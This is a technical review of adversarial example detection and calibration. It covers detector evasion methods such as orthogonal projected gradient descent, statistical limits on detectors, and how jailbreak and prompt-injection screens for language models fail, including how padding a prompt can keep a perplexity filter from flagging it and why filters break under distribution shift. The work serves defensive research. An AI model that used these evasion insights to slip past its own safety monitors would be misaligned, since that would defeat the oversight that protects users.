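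Other detectors have failed in the same way. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detectors, many of which missed attacks even when the attacker did not know which detector was in use. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues later reduced accuracy to 0% on four newer detectors without triggering any of them, in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021).

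The perturbed image has to fool both the classifier and the detector, and an attack that optimises the sum of their losses may improve one at the expense of the other. Bryniarski and colleagues instead work on one goal at a time and remove the part of each step that lies along the other goal's gradient. For example, if the best step against the detector is (1, 1) and the classifier's gradient points along (1, 0), the attack takes the step (0, 1), which leaves the classifier's loss unchanged to a first approximation.

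The conformal argument can limit missed attacks if new attacks come from the same source as the known ones. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a threshold set at the lowest score of any known harmful input, so that the detector catches all of them. With 99 such inputs, a new one from that source would score below the threshold and be missed with probability at most 1%. The guarantee fails once attackers change their method, and the threshold does not limit how many clean inputs the detector rejects.

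### The best test for a known attack

If a designer knew how attacks were distributed, theory would give the best possible detector. Let p₀(x) be the probability of input x among clean inputs and p₁(x) its probability among attacks. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the test that catches the most attacks for a given false-alarm rate rejects inputs with

p₁(x) / p₀(x) > t

The designer sets the threshold t so that the fraction of clean inputs scoring above it equals the accepted false-alarm rate. Rejecting an input x adds p₀(x) to the false-alarm rate and p₁(x) to the detection rate, so it makes sense to reject the inputs with the highest ratio p₁(x)/p₀(x) first.

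Suppose a detector measures one number, which follows a standard normal distribution for clean inputs. If the number has the same spread for attacks but an average of 3, the likelihood ratio of attack to clean inputs rises with the number, so the best test at 1% false alarms rejects everything above 2.33. It catches 75% of the attacks. If attackers lower their average to 1, the same threshold is still the best, but it catches only 9%.

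If the attacks instead cluster around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the ratio is highest near 0. The best test now rejects numbers within about 0.0125 of 0 and catches 10% of the attacks, whereas a threshold of 2.33 catches almost none. The designer therefore needs to know the attack distribution to decide which inputs to reject, as well as where to put the threshold. An attacker who knows the test can change that distribution.

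The designer can also choose t from the costs of the two kinds of error. The expected cost is lowest when

t = (share of clean inputs × cost of a false alarm) / (share of attacks × cost of a missed attack)

If one input in 10,000 is an attack and missing it is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, t is about 100. A common alternative is to maximise the Youden index, which is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. *Beyond Red-Teaming* does this and calls the result the optimal threshold. Maximising the index is equivalent to setting t to 1. With one attack in 10,000 inputs, that is the best choice only if a missed attack is 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm.

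### When attacks are rare

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a detector has a false-alarm rate of 1% and catches 90% of attacks, and one input in 10,000 is an attack. Among a million inputs, it catches 90 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean inputs. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms, or about 0.9%, are real.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 90 in 999,900, or about 0.009%. A conformal threshold for that rate needs at least 11,109 clean calibration inputs. Yu and colleagues' detector was far above this rate even before the better attack. At a 20% false-alarm rate and a 49% detection rate, about one alarm in 4,000 would be real.

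Small changes in the false-alarm rate still affect the workload when attacks are more frequent. Bista and colleagues simulated a mailbox in which 2% of emails were unwanted. For BERT, the conformal threshold reduced false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails and raised the share of alarms that were correct from 70.7% to 77.6%.

### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a good detector for perturbations up to ε can be turned into an equally good classifier for perturbations up to ε/2.

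A detector is robust on a clean input x if it accepts and correctly classifies x, and either rejects or correctly classifies every input within ε of x. The new classifier receives a perturbed input x̂ within ε/2 of x and proceeds as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts x̂, return its label.
2. Otherwise, search within ε/2 of x̂ for an input that the detector accepts, and return that input's label.

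The search must succeed, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may find a different input, but that input is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε away from x. The detector accepts that input and is robust on x, so the label it assigns must be correct.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect up to two wrong digits, since turning one message into the other takes three changes. But the receiver can correct only one, by choosing the nearer message.

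The classifier may be impossible to run in practice because it has to search for an input that the detector accepts. This search is a non-convex problem when the detector is a neural network, and no efficient method is known for it in general. The result doesn't rule out an efficient detector where no efficient classifier exists. But the construction needs no new training data, and Tramèr cites evidence that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. He therefore suggests comparing a detector's claimed robustness with that of the best known classifiers at half the perturbation budget.

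Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors and found that the results claimed for 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than any known at the time. The results claimed for one CIFAR-10 detector were equivalent to 75% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9, but the best classifier reached only 30% at half that budget. Most of these detectors had not been tested against adaptive attacks.

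A claim can look plausible on this test and still be wrong. For Yu and colleagues' detector, subtracting the rates of false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary classifier errors from 100% left a claimed robust accuracy of at least 7%. This was only slightly above the 5% that the best classifier reached at half the budget, but the later attack still brought accuracy close to zero.

Certified defences give some support for the factor of two, because their robustness does not depend on an attack. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255, and a separately developed certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. At twice these budgets, the classifier reached 33% and the detector 32%.

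Moving the threshold can trade false alarms for missed attacks, but Tramèr's result also limits how low the sum of the two rates can go. The best CIFAR-10 classifier he considered had an error of about 21% under perturbations of up to 4/255. If a detector for perturbations of up to 8/255 uses a network that misclassifies 5% of clean images, its rates of false alarms and missed attacks must add up to at least 16%, unless the detector implies a classifier more robust than that one. At 1% false alarms, it would miss at least 15% of attacks.

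### Screening prompts for language models

Language-model developers use detectors to screen prompts for jailbreaks. One such detector, a perplexity filter, rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability. If the model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Adding 20 random-looking tokens with a probability of 1/5,000 each to 180 of these tokens raises the perplexity of the whole prompt only to about 35. A windowed filter scores short stretches separately, so one stretch would have a perplexity of 5,000.

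Perplexity filters can catch strings of odd characters but are unreliable against jailbreaks written in ordinary sentences. Other screens use a classifier trained on harmful requests, or examine the language model's internal activity while it reads the prompt. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four screens that examine internal activity, with a windowed perplexity filter for comparison. They set each threshold from the scores of harmless prompts, allowing false-alarm rates of 1% and 5%.

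Designers favour low false-alarm rates because false alarms interrupt legitimate work and reduce trust in the screen, as *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) argues. *SALLIE* (2026) considered only settings with a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1% on validation data from two language models, and used those that missed the fewest attacks. A conformal threshold at 0.1% needs at least 999 clean inputs, and choosing among many settings on the same data requires a further correction.

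Published false-alarm rates are often much higher. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta that labels text safe or unsafe. On a curated set, it blocked 9% of harmless inputs and missed 15% of violations. On AgentDojo, a test in which attackers plant instructions in the material an AI agent reads, it blocked 10% of harmless inputs and missed 46% of attacks. The classifier was trained to recognise harmful content, but only some misuse of an agent involves such content.

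False-positive rates also depend heavily on what people ask. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports that a classifier not trained for the task flagged 85 of 238 legitimate questions about law and compliance (35.7%). One of the questions was whether posting radical slogans on foreign platforms was a crime under a particular article of law. The errors suggest that the classifier relied on alarming keywords.

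Some screens aren't useful at a low false-alarm rate, whatever their threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a screen that reasons about a request before judging it. Almost all its scores (99.8%) were 0 or 1, which left hardly any room to move the threshold. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it kept only about a tenth of its detection rate. GPT-4o's ten distinct scores caused a less extreme form of the same problem.

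Average measures of performance can hide these problems. Researchers often report the AUROC, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt. If every attack scores higher than 95% of harmless prompts but lower than the other 5%, the AUROC is 0.95, yet a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts catches no attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues found real cases in which AUROC was high but detection was low for particular kinds of jailbreak, and they recommend reporting detection separately for each kind at a fixed low false-alarm rate.

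One of the screens, MTK, scores a prompt by comparing it with 1,600 stored examples, half of them harmful. Tehabsim and colleagues also found that changing these examples changed which attacks the screen caught, even after they recalibrated the threshold. Adding examples of one kind of jailbreak could improve detection of that kind but worsen detection of others.

### When clean inputs change

The conformal guarantee no longer holds if new clean inputs differ from the calibration inputs. Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK to a 5% false-alarm rate on 200 curated instructions, then ran it on harmless prompts from real users. The false-alarm rate rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. The random choice of 200 prompts would typically shift the rate by about 1.5 points, too little to explain the rise. Recalibrating on real prompts brought the rate closer to 5% but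 revealed kinds of attack that MTK mostly missed.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) found a similar failure in a screen that compares the text of AI agents' replies. At its chosen threshold, the screen raised no alarms on 192 harmless calibration replies from either of two models. If new replies were exchangeable with the calibration replies, the probability of a false alarm would be at most 1/193, or 0.5%. But on new request templates and source formats, the screen flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of the other's.

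If the distribution of clean inputs changes only slightly after calibration, a theoretical bound can limit how far the false-alarm rate rises. Bista and colleagues note that if the probability of any set of clean inputs changes by at most v between calibration and use, a threshold calibrated to a false-alarm rate of α will have a rate of at most α + v. For example, if 5% of the clean inputs are of a new kind and the rest are unchanged, v is at most 5%, so a threshold set for 1% gives at most 6%. When they calibrated BERT on one collection of legitimate emails and tested it on another, the rate rose from the 1% target to 2.1%.

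A designer rarely knows v in advance. Estimating it takes a sample of the new inputs, which the designer could simply use to recalibrate instead. If the inputs fall into recognisable kinds, such as short questions and long documents, the designer can also calibrate a separate threshold for each. If each threshold has a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, so does the whole system, however the mixture changes. This guarantee doesn't cover new kinds of input. Attackers may be able to slip inputs into the calibration data, which would also break exchangeability.

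Attacks change as well as clean inputs. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, use conformal calibration to notice when a stream of jailbreak prompts comes from a new attack method. For each known method, they calculate the p-value of a prompt:

p = (1 + number of calibration prompts at least as unusual) / (n + 1)

A small p means the prompt looks unlike that method. For each method, the monitor averages −log p over the last ten prompts. It keeps the lowest average, which belongs to the best-fitting method. If this average exceeds a threshold three times in a row, the monitor raises an alarm and sends every later prompt for stricter review.

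When the prompts come from a known method, p is spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, and −log p averages about 1. The average over ten independent prompts has about a 0.5% chance of exceeding 2. If a new method gives p-values of about 0.02 against every known method, the average is about 3.9, which is easy to distinguish from the known-method average of 1.

Qian and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms for known methods, and that the probability of detecting a sufficiently different new method approaches one exponentially fast as the number of averaged prompts grows. In their tests, the monitor detected 45.8% of new methods, while a version that used the whole history of the stream detected 64.8%. Adding either version to two existing screens caught another 7 to 10 percentage points of the jailbreaks that had originally succeeded.

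The proof assumes that prompts from one method are independent draws from a fixed distribution. An attacker who adjusts each prompt in response to the last answer violates this assumption. The limit on false alarms also applies only to streams of known attacks, so a designer can't use it to predict how often the monitor would flag ordinary users.

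## Can the tuning itself be given a guarantee?

Designers can rarely derive the value of a setting from theory, but theory can limit how far a search for that value goes wrong. They still measure every candidate, and a theorem bounds the gap between the measured results and the true ones. The theorem applies to any defence because it depends only on whether the defence handled each input correctly.

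### The cost of comparing many settings

Suppose a designer tests one setting on m validation inputs, which come independently from the same source as future inputs. Each input counts as 1 if the defence handles it correctly and 0 if not. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded numbers, says that the measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy by t or more with probability at most

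2·e^(−2mt²)

With K settings, the probability that at least one measurement is that far off is at most K times as large. This step, the union bound, holds even if all the settings share the same inputs. Setting the total equal to δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every measured accuracy lies within

t = √( ln(2K/δ) / (2m) )

of its true value. For δ = 5%, the margins in percentage points are:

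| Settings tested K | 300 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 11.8 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| 19,208 | 15.0 | 8.2 | 2.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 17.1 | 9.4 | 3.0 |

The margin depends on the logarithm of K, so searching many settings widens it slightly. With 10,000 inputs, going from 100 settings to 19,208, the number Mendes and colleagues tested, widens it by only 0.6 points. The number of inputs matters more, since halving the margin takes four times as many.

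The setting with the highest measured accuracy has a true accuracy at most 2t below that of the best candidate, because its measurement may be up to t too high and the best candidate's up to t too low. With 100 settings and 10,000 inputs, this gap is at most 4.1 percentage points.

Actual losses tend to be much smaller. Rice and colleagues lost 0.2 points when they chose a stopping epoch with 1,000 images, whereas the bound for a run of 200 epochs allows a loss of 13 points. Networks from neighbouring epochs misclassify many of the same images, so their measurements err in the same direction. The union bound does not take this into account.

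The designer must fix the candidates without looking at the validation inputs. Otherwise a candidate could store those inputs with their labels, score 100% and be useless on anything else. A milder version of this problem occurs when a designer studies the errors, invents a new setting to correct them and tests it on the same inputs.

Automated search can follow this rule, even though each proposal depends on earlier results, if it is limited to a finite grid written down in advance. The bound then covers every point on the grid, with K equal to the size of the grid. Early stopping can be covered in the same way by counting the network at each epoch as a candidate. A grid of 320 configurations with 200 epochs each has 64,000 candidates, and the margin with 10,000 validation inputs is 2.7 points. However, lowering the learning rate when validation accuracy stalls would break the rule, because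 the networks themselves would then depend on the validation inputs.

### What the guarantee covers

The bound applies to whatever the designer measures, so it also covers robustness if the designer measures certified accuracy. Suppose the best of 100 networks has a certified accuracy of 64% on 10,000 fresh images. With 95% confidence, its true certified accuracy, and therefore its robust accuracy, is at least about 62%. No later attack within the budget can invalidate this bound, apart from the small chance of a wrong certificate in randomised smoothing.

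If the designer measures accuracy under attack, the guarantee covers only the attack used. PixelDefend's accuracy under attack was originally measured at 75%. With 100 candidate settings and 10,000 images, the bound would have put its true accuracy under that attack at about 73% or more. A stronger attack later reduced its accuracy to about 10%, which doesn't contradict the bound. Such a measurement can still rule out a setting, because if measured accuracy under one attack is 40%, robust accuracy is at most about 42%.

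### Learn Then Test

Designers often want a setting that meets a requirement, such as a false-alarm rate below 1%, rather than the one with the highest accuracy. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, give a general method for this:

1. List the candidates, and state a risk limit α and a failure probability δ.
2. For each candidate, suppose that its true risk exceeds α, and calculate a p-value. A small p-value means that a measured risk this low would then be unlikely.
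3. Keep the candidates with small enough p-values. In the simplest version, the cut-off is δ/K.
4. Choose any of the candidates that remain.

Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every remaining candidate has a true risk of at most α. The designer can therefore choose among them by any criterion, even one measured on the same data. In Potdevin and colleagues' grid search, for example, Learn Then Test could guarantee that the chosen network also meets their clean-accuracy requirement on new images.

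Hoeffding's inequality gives a p-value of e^(−2m(α − r)²) for a measured risk r below α. A candidate then passes if r is at least √(ln(K/δ)/(2m)) below α, which is the same union bound in one-sided form. The method improves on this with sharper p-values and better ways of handling many candidates.

Sharper p-values matter most when the risk limit is small. With 100 candidate settings, 10,000 inputs and δ = 5%, the Hoeffding version requires a measured risk at least 1.95 percentage points below the limit, so no setting can pass if the limit is a 1% false-alarm rate. For yes-or-no outcomes, Angelopoulos and colleagues instead use the exact binomial probability, which accepts a setting with up to 68 false alarms in 10,000 inputs.

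The designer can avoid dividing δ by K if the candidates have a natural order from safest to riskiest. Fixed-sequence testing checks them in that order, each at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. It can keep a setting that breaks the limit only if it passes the first such setting in the order, which happens with probability at most δ. Detector thresholds can be ordered from highest to lowest, because lowering the threshold can only add false alarms. In the example above, the allowance rises from 68 false alarms to 83.

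The order of the settings must not come from the calibration data. Suppose 100 settings all lie just above the risk limit and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If their results are independent, at least one passes with probability 99.4%, and sorting by measured risk would put one that passed by luck first.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also tried a bound that covers every value of a setting at once. As they expected, it performed poorly, because it solves a harder problem than the designer needs solved.

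*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) compares Learn Then Test with an ordinary search, which picks the configuration with the lowest measured error. The comparison used 12 configurations of a simple classifier for pictures of clothing, with an error limit of 20% and δ = 20%. In one run with 10,000 images, eight configurations had measured errors between 20.1% and 29.7% and failed the test. The other four had errors of about 16% and passed. Over 100 random splits of the data, the ordinary search picked a configuration that exceeded the limit 53% of the time, compared with 3% for Learn Then Test.

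This comparison makes the method look better at choosing than it is. All 12 configurations are measured on the same images, so the one with the lowest measured error also has the lowest p-value. If any configuration passes, that one does, and Farzaneh and Simeone choose it. Their version therefore makes the same choice as the ordinary search or makes none. If both methods were run on the same splits, Learn Then Test must have returned nothing in about half of them. Refusing to choose on weak evidence is useful, but the method leads to a different setting only when the designer picks among the configurations that pass by another criterion, such as speed.

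### Detectors and safety filters

Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method to a detector for CIFAR-10 that rejects images unlike its training data. For each image it accepts, the system returns a list of possible labels. It has two thresholds, one for rejecting images and one for choosing which labels go on the list. They wanted to reject at most 5% of CIFAR-10 images and omit the correct label from at most 1% of the lists, with δ = 10%.

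Each threshold had 1,001 possible values, which gave about a million pairs. Each pair's p-value is the larger of its p-values for the two risks, because a pair has to meet both limits. The procedure tested the most promising pairs first and, whenever one passed, moved its share of δ to neighbouring pairs. Dividing δ by a million would have made the test very strict. With 8,000 calibration images, the chosen thresholds broke a limit in 10% of random splits, which matches δ.

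The detector also rejected more than 99% of ImageNet photographs shrunk to the same size. None of these was an attack, so this result is little evidence about adversarial examples.

Safety filters for language models use similar methods. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes two ways to set an alarm threshold. One controls the risk on average, as a conformal threshold does. The other controls it with high probability for the chosen threshold, so the threshold is more cautious and typically requires more data. *MultiRisk* (2025) handles several filters in a fixed order, where the first score to exceed its threshold determines what the system does. It sets the thresholds to keep each risk within its own limit.

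A designer may also treat every calibration score as a possible threshold. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) does this, testing each of n scores at δ/n. Suppose n = 1,000, δ = 10% and at most 5% of accepted inputs may be errors. With an exact binomial bound, a threshold that accepts no errors needs at least 180 accepted inputs to pass. If the designer fixed a single threshold in advance, 45 would be enough.

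As with conformal thresholds, these guarantees fail when the inputs change. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested screens that read a language model's internal activity. With thresholds carried over from other data, its main screens blocked most of the harmless requests that shared topics with harmful ones. According to the paper, choosing a threshold from the final test errors only fits it to that benchmark. Its reference screens still blocked 9 to 18 of 70 harmless requests. With so few requests, even a single screen's measured blocking rate can be off by 16 points at 95% confidence.

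Attackers make the tuning of a filter harder to guarantee than that of an image classifier. A classifier's certified accuracy is an average over ordinary images, and the certificate already covers the worst perturbation of each image. A jailbreak does not start from an ordinary input, so the filter's designer would need a representative sample of future jailbreaks. Farzaneh and Simeone list changes between calibration and deployment as an open problem.

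### Later extensions

Strong attacks are slow, so a designer may not want to run one on 10,000 images for every candidate setting. Farzaneh and Simeone describe a 2024 extension, adaptive Learn Then Test, that processes inputs one at a time and can stop once it has enough evidence.

Suppose a designer wants a setting whose accuracy under attack is at least 50%. Each candidate setting starts with a score of 1, which is multiplied by 1.2 for each attacked image classified correctly and by 0.8 for each one misclassified. The designer accepts a candidate if its score reaches 2,000. If the true accuracy is below 50%, the score shrinks on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 2,000 is at most 1 in 2,000. With 100 candidates, the probability of accepting any whose true accuracy is below 50% is therefore at most 5%. A candidate with a true accuracy of 80% typically reaches 2,000 after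 about 75 images, and one with 60% after about 380.

The scores also help decide which candidates to test further. Farzaneh and Simeone tried this on 20 configurations of a wireless scheduler. In about 335 rounds of testing focused on high scorers, they found half as many good configurations as random testing found in 2,000 rounds.

Another extension combines many quick measurements with a few slow ones. In Farzaneh and Simeone's version, a model labels many inputs, people label a few, and the differences between the model's labels and the people's are used to correct the model's bias. A designer could do the same with a weak and a strong attack. Suppose the network misclassifies 40% of 10,000 images under the weak attack. The designer then runs both attacks on 500 other images, and the network misclassifies an additional 6% under the strong one. The estimated error under the strong attack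 is 46%, with a standard error of about 1.2 points. Running only the strong attack on the 500 images would give a standard error of 2.2 points. The estimate would still apply only to that strong attack.

Some extensions weaken the guarantee to let more candidates pass. They limit the expected share of bad settings among those that pass, rather than the probability that any bad setting passes. Farzaneh and Simeone use this to find short prompts for a language model that judges film reviews. They limit the expected share of unreliable prompts to 10%, then deploy the shortest prompt that passes. If ten prompts pass and one is unreliable, the limit is met, but the unreliable prompt could be the shortest every time, so a designer who deploys a single setting needs the original guarantee.

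### Scaling laws for adversarial training

These tests accept candidates from any source that hasn't used the calibration data, including formulas fitted to smaller models. Such scaling laws were already common for language and image models when *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) noted that there were almost none for robustness. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, then fitted several to adversarial training on CIFAR-10. One has the form

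loss = A/Nᵖ + B/D^q + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images and E is a floor that no amount of training can lower. B and E also depend on the quality of the images, most of which came from generative models. This is a curve fitted to experiments, with no proof behind it. The experiments covered eight network sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, and up to 100 million images.

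Training computation is proportional to N × D, so the formula gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between N and D. With high-quality images, the two should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the computation, the network should be about 3.0 times as large and trained on about 3.3 times as many images.

This advice worked in practice. The fits suggested that the best existing model, with 267 million weights, was too large for the computation spent on it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same computation to train a network with 79 million weights, which reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.7% for the larger model. A bigger training run reached 73.7%. The fits also suggest that a network half the best size could match its accuracy with 2.2 times as many training images, which takes only about 10% more computation. A designer who needs the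 network to run faster may accept the extra training.

Long extrapolations are less reliable. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, but this depends on the formula's floor, the lowest loss it allows. For one set of training images, they compared predictions at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, thousands of times more than their largest runs used. A fit without a floor predicts a loss of 0.50. Two fits with floors of 0.56 and 0.55 predict losses of 0.61 and 0.63, respectively, and neither allows a loss of 0.50.

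A test with people gives some separate support for the 90% limit. Three members of the team labelled the attacked images that fooled their best network. Assuming people would label all the other images correctly, human accuracy would average about 90%. Some of the errors occurred because the attack had changed what the picture appeared to show.

The fits cover the size of the network and the amount of data, but not the settings of the defence. Bartoldson and colleagues kept the attack at ten steps and the TRADES penalty weight at 5 throughout. They had to search for new learning rates as the data grew, from 0.3 for up to 10 million images to 0.1 for 300 million.

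### From narrow networks to wide ones

A designer can also tune a narrow network and carry the settings over to a wide one, but under the usual setup the best learning rate changes with width. For example, if a final layer adds up n units that each output 1, an update that raises every weight by 0.01 raises the sum by 1 when n = 100 and by 10 when n = 1,000. Dividing the layer's learning rate by ten in the wider network restores the original effect.

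*Tensor Programs V* (2022) applies this idea to every layer through the maximal update parametrisation, or μP, a set of rules that keeps the effect of an update roughly the same at any width. The best learning rate and the best spread of initial weights then also stay the same, as *Sparse maximal update parameterization* (2024) explains, so the designer can do most of the tuning on a small model.

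The theorem covers only how the size of an update behaves as the width goes to infinity. The claim that the best learning rate stays the same in real networks is based on observation, and it has limits. *u-μP* (2024), which uses a modified version of the rules, found that the best learning rate was constant across widths but drifted slightly with the number of training steps and the batch size, and more with depth. According to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), recent research finds that the transfer works mainly early in training, and that extending it requires adjusting weight decay.

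These results come from ordinary training and may not carry over to adversarial training. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), a study of networks for particle physics, notes that the method generally can't transfer regularisation settings, which keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. One such setting, weight decay, changed accuracy under attack by about seven points in Pang and colleagues' tests. The TRADES weight also multiplies a penalty in the loss, so it may not transfer either.

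Bartoldson and colleagues set the learning rate by the amount of data alone, even though their networks differed more than fiftyfold in size. This suggests that one value can work across sizes, but it doesn't show that the value was the best for each. Before relying on a transferred setting, a designer could find its best value at two or three small widths and check that this value stays the same.
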